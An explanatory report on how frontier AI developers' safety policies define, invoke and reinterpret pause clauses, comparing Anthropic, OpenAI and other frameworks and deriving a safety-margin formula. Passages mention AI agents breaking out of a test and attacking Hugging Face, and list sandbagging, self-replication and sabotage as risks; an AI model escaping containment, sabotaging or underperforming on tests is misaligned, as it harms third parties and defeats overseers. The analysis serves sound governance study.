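# When AI developers pause: how stop-work clauses in safety policies are defined, invoked and reinterpreted

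## What is a pause trigger, and what can it stop?

Several companies that build advanced AI models have published safety policies that require them to stop some work if a stated condition is met. The condition is the trigger, and the provision requiring the stop is a pause clause. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber-attack ability in its policy. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, but let work that met them continue.

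A partial stop of this kind is hard to judge from the announcement alone. Readers also need to know what the clause required, whose finding triggered it, and how long the stop had to last.

### Where the clauses come from

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first policy followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It was the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A month later, in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) gave the idea a name when they asked the major AI companies to make "if-then" commitments to take specific safety measures if they find specific dangerous capabilities in their systems.

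That formula omits stopping, which is a fallback for when the safety measures are late. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer whose author had worked with METR on the idea, includes it in a longer version: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if it needs time to put them there. According to the primer, Anthropic's first policy included a commitment to pause on these terms.

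A developer must stop work only when the model has the dangerous ability and the safeguards that the policy requires are not working. A developer that always has its safeguards ready in time will never have to stop. The primer describes this as a benefit, because the threat of delay gives a company a reason to hire security staff years ahead. But a long stretch without pauses is weak evidence of whether a company is following its policy, because the safeguards may have been ready or the company may have ignored the clause.

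Pause triggers became part of an international agreement in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed up to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the opening day of a summit in Seoul. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. The companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. In the most extreme circumstances, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep the risk below those thresholds, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

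The promise is weaker than that sentence suggests. The full text, which the document archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lets each company set its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judge for itself whether the remaining risk falls below them. A company may also change its approach if it publicly explains why. The commitments are voluntary. In the UK government's announcement, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the 2023 paper, welcomed the commitment to halt dangerous models and added that regulation would have to accompany it.

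By December 2025, METR had listed twelve published policies. Nine contained conditions for halting release and eight for halting development, so a safety policy can have no pause clause, or one that covers only release or only development.

### The six elements of a clause

The six parts of a pause clause are its condition, evidence, decision-maker, action, scope and exit. The short example below is invented and includes all six.

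> If the safety team's tests show that a model can break into a well-defended network without human help, the chief executive must stop all training and release of that model until outside reviewers confirm that its safeguards hold.

| Element | Words in the invented clause | What turns on them |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | "can break into a well-defended network without human help" | Without the last three words, the clause would catch much weaker models. |
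| Evidence | "the safety team's tests show" | "Tests cannot rule out" would make an inconclusive result a reason to stop. |
| Decision-maker | "the chief executive" | The same person answers for the launch date. |
| Action | "must stop" | Under "may consider stopping", the company keeps to the clause even if it carries on. |
| Scope | "all training and release of that model" | Staff may go on using the model, and work on its successor continues. |
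| Exit | "until outside reviewers confirm that its safeguards hold" | Without these words, management could restart on any day and for any reason. |

The condition in a pause trigger is a fact about the model, which is different from the evidence someone has to see before acting on it. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, for example, a condition for weapons of mass destruction is that a model's advice would give a substantial chance (say, above 10 per cent) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon to a malicious person with a college education, six months and perhaps $50,000. Nobody can test that directly, so developers run easier tests, which leave doubt. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues say that a test can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, since a model may do better with different prompting or further training. A clause that requires proof will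 therefore trigger a pause later, possibly much later, than one that requires only doubt. OpenAI acted on doubt when it paused part of the Astra work.

Real clauses tend to be vague about who decides and what action they must take. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against practice in other high-risk industries. It found that most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to steps as serious as pausing development, and that it is unclear who has the final decision or a veto. An outsider cannot establish afterwards whether a company kept a commitment worded this way.

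The Seoul promise looks uneven by the same criteria. The action it promises is firm, and it covers development as well as release, but the company chooses the threshold, gathers the evidence and judges the result.

### The stages at which work can stop

Developers build a model in stages, and a pause clause may apply to only some of them. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of data, using thousands of chips for weeks or months. Pausing at this stage leaves expensive hardware idle unless the company has other work for it. Developers save copies of the model during training, so they can resume from the latest one instead of starting over.

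In reinforcement learning (RL), the next stage, the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. The tasks now include running code and using software tools, so this stage carries its own risks before any customer uses the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the company's most advanced RL runs, together with internal use, among the work it had considered riskiest. Stopping at this stage directly delays the next product. Because a developer has many runs under way or planned, it can also hold the largest while smaller ones proceed, as OpenAI did that August.

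A clause that stops only pre-training may have limited effect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that improvements in AI models increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. A developer could fully comply with a pre-training ban and still make an existing model considerably more dangerous.

Evaluation, the testing of a model for dangerous abilities, is the awkward stage. A realistic test of hacking skill gives the model tools and something to attack, so the test can itself cause harm. Yet a company that stops testing also cuts off the evidence it needs in order to restart. OpenAI met this problem by moving safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first, ahead of other paused work. (Alignment is the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend.)

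Internal use means a company's own staff working with an unreleased model, typically to write code or run experiments. Pausing internal use slows every team that relies on the model, including those working on other projects. This kind of pause is the hardest for outsiders to confirm because customers see no change.

A halt to release, by contrast, is visible to everyone. It costs revenue and gives competitors time, but research and work on the next model continue inside the company. Withdrawing a model after release is worse for the company because customers have already built products on it. Which stop costs the most depends on the company's position, and few figures are public. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't give an amount.

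The right stage also depends on the danger. Halting release may be enough to prevent misuse, since criminals cannot get help from a model they cannot access. But it does not stop a thief from copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or the model from breaking out of its test environment. OpenAI's first policy, from December 2023, reflected this difference. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, OpenAI could not release a model still rated "high" after mitigation, and could not further develop one still rated "critical". The primer's own example is stricter, and says a developer that cannot protect such a model should not even store it. The developer would probably have to stop at the first warning signs, before the model acquires the dangerous ability, which is why some policies set an alert threshold below the capability threshold.

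### What sets a stop off, and how firmly

The triggers discussed so far are capability triggers, which respond to what a model could do. An incident trigger responds to something that has happened, such as a security breach. OpenAI described one in its August 2026 account of new monitoring rules. When the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

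All six elements are present or nearly so, and the rule is stricter than most capability clauses. It sets a deadline, gives the decision to on-call staff, and treats doubt as a reason to stop. It can be this strict because it stops only one activity, perhaps for an hour. Its weakness is that it applies only after something has gone wrong. Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer gets little chance to learn from a first accident when the harm is irreversible, as with the release of an engineered pathogen. Capability triggers exist for those cases, although capabilities are hard to measure.

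Researchers disagree about how much judgement a trigger should leave. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted government policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches set milestones. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree on a rule that applies only if it advances quickly. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided over such red lines. One former researcher at a leading AI company called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Even supporters thought that the more exactly a threshold is defined, for instance as a score on a named test, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to represent. Another worry was that a line drawn too early would hold back useful work.

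No pause clause is fully automatic, because someone has to accept that a test result is valid and that it meets the condition. Clauses differ in how much they leave to decide after that. A clause that leaves little to decide will sometimes halt the wrong work, but outsiders can at least check whether the company obeyed it.

Many triggers call for more safeguards, and a pause is only one possible consequence. News that a model has crossed a danger threshold therefore does not show whether work has to stop. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists both pauses in deployment and set levels of information security among the responses in company policies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that during 2025 several companies could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released the models with added safeguards. Even OpenAI's highest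 level, Critical, works partly in this way. When the company concluded on 1 September 2026 that Astra met the Critical threshold, it described the consequence in *Path to Astra* (2026) as stronger safeguards during development and before release.

### Invoked, discretionary or changed

When a developer stops work, or continues when a stop seemed due, one of three things has happened. The developer may have invoked a clause, citing its written policy as the reason for stopping. It may have made a discretionary pause, which management chose although no clause required it. Or it may have weakened the clause, either by publishing new wording (a revision) or by reading the existing wording so that it applies less or later (a reinterpretation).

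Applying the test requires the policy text in force on the day, the company's stated reason and the next version of the policy. Press reports are not enough. In *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Axios reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Confirming that requirement means checking the framework itself, because a company can cite its policy for a stop that the policy did not require. If a clause merely permits a stop, the stop is discretionary even when the company cites the clause, because carrying on would also have complied with it.

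Classifying a decision this way does not settle whether it was a good one. A discretionary pause can be longer and more costly than any the policy requires, but it gives little assurance that the developer will pause next time, when the commercial reasons to continue may be stronger. A revision can correct a badly drawn threshold. But Stelling and colleagues found commitments that appeared to have weakened without clear justification, and warn that outsiders cannot easily tell weakening from legitimate adaptation unless companies publish a log of changes with reasons. Reinterpretation is even harder to detect, because the published text stays the same and outsiders may see only that work continued.

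## What do the current policies say must stop, and when?

OpenAI's policy requires it to halt further development of a model that reaches the Critical level of danger. Anthropic commits to a delay in only two situations, and both depend on how advanced its competitors are and how well they control their risks. Other large developers' policies range between a flat promise to stop and a list of possible responses.

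Both companies may soon change these texts. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, because models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds in a document that mostly dates from 2023. OpenAI appears not to have published a new edition by mid-November, which leaves the April 2025 edition in force. Anthropic's latest policy appears to be version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic is considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

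### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) names four developments that call for stronger protection:

- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons.
- AI that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind.
- AI that a company relies on so heavily that the system could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences.
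- AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research in sensitive fields, above all AI research itself.

For each one, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry, and the two can differ widely. If a model could replace experts in developing new weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use. Those protections include filters on dangerous requests, checks on trusted users and security controls. It would also identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers on detecting them.

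Anthropic recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry: a developer should make a strong argument that neither using its product nor stealing the model's weights would make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require protection against even well-funded and well-staffed attackers. It uses these recommendations to guide its own work but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic could therefore carry out its whole plan and still fall short of the standard it considers safe.

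None of the company plans includes a stop. Anthropic turns many of them into dated goals in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes these as public goals on which it will grade itself, not hard commitments. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that finds ways round its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished on 6 October 2026. If it had missed the deadline, the policy would have required it to discuss the failure in its next Risk Report, an assessment it publishes every three to six months, but work on its models could have continued.

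### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic's commitments to delay are in an appendix on competitors, and they apply only to "highly capable" models, which are those that Anthropic concludes cross the threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its normal pace for reasons that plausibly include automation.

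This definition leaves out the other three dangers. A model that could help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon would trigger a commitment to delay only if it also crossed the research threshold.

Appendix A then describes three scenarios:

If Anthropic has developed or will imminently develop a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it commits to delaying development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

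Anthropic will match or exceed its competitors' overall reduction of risk if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until, as far as it can tell, it has done so.

**General upleveling.** If a competitor has adopted a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but "will not necessarily delay AI development and deployment".

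The standard of evidence for Anthropic's duty to delay favours continuing development. Anthropic needs clear evidence about its rivals before the duty begins, but the duty ends once Anthropic stops believing that its lead is significant. A rival's surprise announcement could end a delay even if Anthropic had made no progress on the safety problem that caused it.

The two scenarios that require a delay leave a large gap between them. Suppose Anthropic and one rival are both about to build highly capable models, and the rival publishes nothing useful about its safeguards. No commitment to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and lacks strong evidence that the rival is safe. This may well be the most common case, since developers keep much of their progress secret, and Anthropic itself says it will often lack the information to know which scenario it is in.

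Anthropic might justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other developers' systems already create. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the policy requires approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. If Anthropic also judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' abilities and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. These steps make it harder for Anthropic to continue quietly, but they do not require it to stop.

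For every other situation, Anthropic added an assurance in April 2026 that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. Such a pause would be discretionary. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, normally make the final decision on development and release.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticises Anthropic's current policy for dropping the company's commitments to slow or stop unilaterally if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. He is largely right, with the one exception that Anthropic would still have to delay if it were clearly ahead, whether or not anyone else did.

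### Anthropic's threshold finding in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the research threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The quotation comes from *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, citing Gizmodo, also reports that Anthropic said it had met the threshold. A day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

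The two statements are compatible, because either the expected pace of progress or a single model's ability can meet the threshold. But they make Appendix A hard to apply, because its commitments concern a highly capable model rather than a trend like the one Anthropic found. The words "will imminently develop" might cover the future models Anthropic has in mind, although according to Zinner the filing does not identify them or indicate when they will arrive. Even then, Anthropic would need clear evidence about its competitors before it had to delay anything. The company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

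The finding does trigger the company plan for automated research. Under that plan, Anthropic must undertake ambitious security projects and test its models systematically for signs of dangerous behaviour. It must also keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious conduct by staff or AI systems. The plan sets no deadline for this work and does not require development to wait until it is finished.

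Anthropic must also obtain a full external review when a Risk Report covers highly capable models and its public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. METR had already reviewed part of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The policy gives such reviewers the right to publish their disagreement, but not the power to order a pause.

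### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists three areas where OpenAI's thresholds apply: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, a High capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and a Critical capability could create new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

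OpenAI keeps a second group of risks under study because it does not yet understand them well or cannot test for them properly. These include autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps running without human help, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Neither has a High or Critical threshold, so neither can trigger the pause clause by itself.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, but it can continue training the model. At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

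For Critical models, the framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 edition sets out standards for High but not yet for Critical.

To end the halt, OpenAI has to write the standard, and then its safeguards have to reduce the risk sufficiently. OpenAI controls both steps. It could avoid the halt altogether by writing the standard in advance, which would be a good result only if the standard were demanding and not written to fit the safeguards already in place.

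Much depends on the word "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 edition, approves of the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but finds it very unclear "what level of assurance would suffice". The Safety Advisory Group, a team of OpenAI's internal safety leaders, reviews the evidence. It can recommend approving a release, running more tests or strengthening protection, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision.

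### OpenAI's exception for what rivals do

OpenAI's framework also has a competitor clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may change the safeguards it requires for that kind of ability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

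The clause does not mention cancelling a halt. It could still shorten one, since a lower requirement for safeguards is easier to meet.

Anthropic and OpenAI both allow for a reckless rival in their policies, but they place the burden of proof differently. OpenAI must add safeguards or stop by default, and it can relax that duty only after establishing facts about a rival. Anthropic has no duty to delay until it establishes facts about its rivals, so when little is known about what they are doing, it can continue while OpenAI would still have to add safeguards or stop.

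### OpenAI's newer reviews at each stage

Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has described a stricter practice alongside the framework. The change followed a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI divides its work into research, internal use and external release, and says a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

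Requiring such a review holds the model back by default until someone concludes that the safeguards are good enough, whereas a capability trigger lets work continue until someone concludes that the model is dangerous.

It is less clear how firmly the rule binds OpenAI. The company writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these judgements and that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, which leaves open who must approve a move to the next stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, went further and argued that structured safety documents "should be required" before any of the company's most advanced reinforcement learning runs continues. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and said OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice. Until OpenAI codifies it, the company could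 change these rules without revising the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how its practices align with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

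The other large developers published shorter clauses. Microsoft's was the broadest. In February 2025 it promised to pause both development and deployment if it identified a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, until mitigation practices caught up. Amazon's clause, from the same month, promised only not to deploy a model that exceeded the company's thresholds without appropriate safeguards.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also focuses on release. A model that reaches one of the framework's "critical capability levels" can become generally available only after a governance body has accepted the safety case.

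Meta's February 2025 framework called for the company to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk. The word "uniquely" narrows the clause, because Meta could argue that it no longer applies once a rival's model offers the same dangerous help. The clause may therefore depend on competitors' models, even though its condition does not mention them.

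The August 2025 framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, treated stopping as an emergency measure. Its possible responses included a temporary full shutdown of a system if keeping it running would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. This could stop a system already in use, but the framework gave little indication of when xAI would hold back a model still in training.

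| Developer and situation | Condition | What stops | Who decides | Exit | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, clearly ahead | It has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Development and release, as needed | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A strong argument that risk is contained, or loss of the lead | "Will" |
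| Anthropic, rivals safe | Strong evidence that all rivals with such models can show that risk is contained | Development and release, as needed | The same two officers | Anthropic matches the rivals' risk reduction | "Will" |
| Anthropic, other cases | None specified | Development, release or both | The same two officers | None specified | "Would strongly consider" |
| OpenAI, High | A model reaches High in one of three areas | Release | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | "Do not deploy" |
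| OpenAI, Critical | A model reaches Critical in one of three areas | Further development | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards, and they sufficiently minimise the risk | "Halt" |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | A model reaches a critical capability level | General release | A company governance body | That body accepts the safety case | "Only after" approval |
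| Meta (2025) | A model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Development | Senior leaders | Mitigation becomes possible | "Will" |
| Microsoft (2025) | Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk | Development and release | Executives responsible for AI governance | Mitigation catches up with the risk | "Will" |
| Amazon (2025) | A model exceeds a threshold without appropriate safeguards | Release | Senior executives | Appropriate safeguards are in place | "Will not" |
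| xAI (2025) | Running a system would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe | The running system | xAI | A more targeted response is ready | One possible step |

A clause with "will" in the last column can still be weak. Microsoft and Meta both use firm language about stopping, but each decides for itself whether it can mitigate the risk. A company that is optimistic about its safeguards could keep either promise without ever pausing. The word "appropriate" gives Amazon's clause the same weakness.

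### How an outside study scored the commitments

The December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues compares twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the whole process. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent.

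The best score for the commitment to halt was 50 per cent, and eight of the twelve developers scored 25 per cent or less. These scores measure how clear and complete the written promises are. They cannot predict whether a company would stop in an emergency, and a developer with a vague policy may turn out more cautious than one with a precise one.

The study also came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so it scored an earlier version that still committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

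## How is a trigger condition defined and measured?

Developers cannot test for a catastrophe directly, so they use easier tests to judge whether a model has met the condition in their policy. They start with a harm they fear and a threat model, which is an account of who might cause the harm and how an AI model would help them. They use these to set a capability threshold, then choose a test, score the model and decide whether it has met the condition. Every step takes judgement, so two careful teams that fear the same harm can reach different decisions.

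### From a feared harm to a decision

Biological weapons are a well-documented example. In its first RSP, Anthropic (2023) described the harm as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. To judge what would have happened anyway, Anthropic compared its models with a baseline of search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' language models because including them would let a developer excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's.

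Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) focuses its threat model on people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Biosecurity specialists had advised the company that making these weapons takes a lot of knowledge and often fails, and that a model would contribute most through repeated help over a long period. Anthropic therefore worried more about sustained coaching than about single facts, such as the formula of a nerve agent. A company that worried mainly about well-funded laboratories would need different tests.

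The resulting threshold is the ability to "significantly assist" such people in obtaining, producing or deploying a weapon. Anthropic attached no number to "significantly". Its first policy did set a numerical threshold for another danger, a model that copies itself and survives without human help. A model would meet it by succeeding at 50 per cent of the listed tasks. Although this threshold was easy to check, Anthropic concluded that ability at that level did not call for stronger safeguards, and in October 2024 it downgraded the threshold to a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing.

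The tests use harmless tasks in place of the dangerous one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes several for ChatGPT agent, a product released in July 2025 that browses the web and runs code for its users. The results were mixed:

- On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the model did no better than earlier ones, though all of them beat the average human score of 40 per cent.
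- On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than the earlier models but stayed below the 42 per cent of the median PhD scientist.
- On questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, it beat the 63 per cent of an expert at the 80th percentile but not the experts' consensus score of 80 per cent.
- On ten very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature, it answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3.

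Seven specialists also spent three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous requests. They expected it to substantially help graduate students who had laboratory experience, but they found errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced user's work and thousands of dollars.

OpenAI published no formula for combining all this into one answer. Whether the model was compared with typical people or with experts could by itself change the conclusion, since it beat typical people on some tests and lost to experts on others. A reasonable committee could have decided either way, so the outcome depended heavily on whether the committee needed proof that the model had met the trigger condition or proof that it had not.

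### The burden of proof

The burden of proof determines what happens after an inconclusive test. A developer that has to act only on proof of danger can continue work, while one that has to act unless danger has been ruled out must add safeguards or stop. This difference matters more as models improve because, as Anthropic notes, it takes longer to determine a model's status when it is close to a threshold.

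Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force in May 2025, allowed Anthropic to release a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough away, so it had to treat any model that was too close to call as if it had crossed a threshold.

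Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed the threshold for its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, but it "could not rule out the need" for them and released the model with them in place. The model clearly outperformed its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from anything they had tried before. The safeguards included filters that block dangerous biological information and stronger security against theft of the model's weights.

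The finding did not lead to a pause because the safeguards were ready. Anthropic had decided to prepare them after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it judged that later models would soon be near the threshold. It continued its evaluation and said it might return to the weaker ASL-2 protections if the model turned out not to need stronger ones.

OpenAI reasoned similarly two months later. It rated ChatGPT agent High for biological and chemical risk, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It argued, in part, that recent gains might each look minor in isolation but could together carry a model across the threshold. A developer that compares each model only with the one before could miss that crossing.

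This rating also led to safeguards rather than a pause. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review. Fortune also quoted an OpenAI employee who said that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI gave the same precautionary rating to a version of GPT-5. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, praised the approach as an example for other developers.

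OpenAI was less cautious about hacking. ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3 on security puzzles, and no model could complete simulated attacks on small networks without some of the solution code. OpenAI concluded that ChatGPT agent was below High, even though it warned that the results were probably lower bounds of the model's ability. The conclusion may well have been right, but OpenAI took the results as evidence that the model lacked the capability and made no allowance for doubt.

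Acting on doubt was relatively easy in both biological cases because each company could still release its product. If the required action is to stop training, a false alarm may delay work by months. OpenAI's partial pause of work on Astra in 2026 is a rarer example of a company accepting some delay while the evidence was inconclusive.

### How large the safety margin has to be

A developer that first acts when a model reaches the capability threshold will be late, because models keep improving between tests and while staff build safeguards. A simple formula for the necessary margin assumes that one test measures the dangerous ability and that the developer has agreed which score, called the danger threshold, corresponds to the capability threshold. The developer has to act at a lower score, called the alert threshold, and the distance between the two scores is the buffer.

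A model may narrowly miss the alert threshold at one test and not be tested again for m months. If it gains g points a month, it can be gm points above that threshold before anyone notices. The developer then needs L months to build safeguards, during which the model or its successor gains another gL points.

The score may also be too low by chance. If the typical size of this error (its standard deviation) is σ, a further margin of zσ covers it, where z depends on how confident the developer wants to be. Subtracting all three amounts gives

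**alert threshold = danger threshold − g(m + L) − zσ**

In a hypothetical example, a model gains 1.25 points a month, the developer tests it every three months, and safeguards take four months to prepare. The measurement error is 1.5 points. Setting z to 1.645 guards against too low a score in 95 per cent of cases, if the errors follow a normal distribution. The model gains 1.25 × 7 = 8.75 points over the combined seven months, and the allowance for error adds 1.645 × 1.5 = 2.47 points. The buffer is therefore 11.2 points, or about nine months of progress. With a danger threshold of 60, the developer would have to act at a score of 48.8.

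| Case | Buffer in points | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 11.2 | 9 |
| Growth doubles to 2.5 points a month | 20.0 | 8 |
| Tests come every six months | 15.0 | 12 |
| Measurement error doubles to 3 points | 13.7 | 11 |
| Training stops at the alert, so the model gains nothing while staff build safeguards | 6.2 | 5 |

In the last row, the developer pauses training at the alert. This prevents the growth that would otherwise occur during the four months of building safeguards, so the developer can set the alert five points higher than if it kept training. Stopping one training run has this effect only if the company does not build a stronger model in another run in the meantime.

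The formula also quantifies the effect of the burden of proof. Ignoring growth, the alert is set 2.5 points below the danger threshold if the rule requires action until danger is ruled out, and 2.5 points above it if the rule requires equally confident proof of danger. In this example, the difference is about 4.9 points, or four months of progress.

A careful trigger therefore takes effect long before any harm is visible, which makes it hard to defend inside a company. The person asking for a stop has to admit that the model is probably nine months from the threshold and has hurt nobody. If the safeguards are ready in time, there will be no disaster to show that the request was necessary, and if progress slows, the request will look like a mistake.

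Anyone who would rather continue can also argue for more optimistic inputs. Assuming growth of 1 point a month, two months for safeguards and an error of 1 point cuts the buffer from 11.2 to 6.6 points, although each assumption is only somewhat more optimistic and none would look reckless on its own. A developer can guard against this pressure by committing to the inputs before it knows the next score.

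The margin could also be expressed as risk. *Responsible Scaling*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tentatively proposed that companies set the threshold for ASL-3 at a hundredth of the risk level chosen for ASL-4, the next level up. If ASL-4 began at a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent before accounting for safeguards, ASL-3 would begin at 0.0001 per cent on the same basis. This would let the public debate how much risk is acceptable, but developers would first have to convert scores on biology questions into yearly probabilities of disaster.

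### Anthropic's sixfold margin

Anthropic's first policy included a buffer measured in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that would have been needed to produce a given model if training methods had not improved. Anthropic aimed to design tests that a model would trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. It planned to repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools.

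The arithmetic resembles the formula above, except that the margins multiply. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test could grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 short of the danger point. That factor had to cover measurement error and any training done during testing. It left little time to build safeguards, so under the policy Anthropic would pause training and analyse the result if a test triggered before the security measures for the next level were ready.

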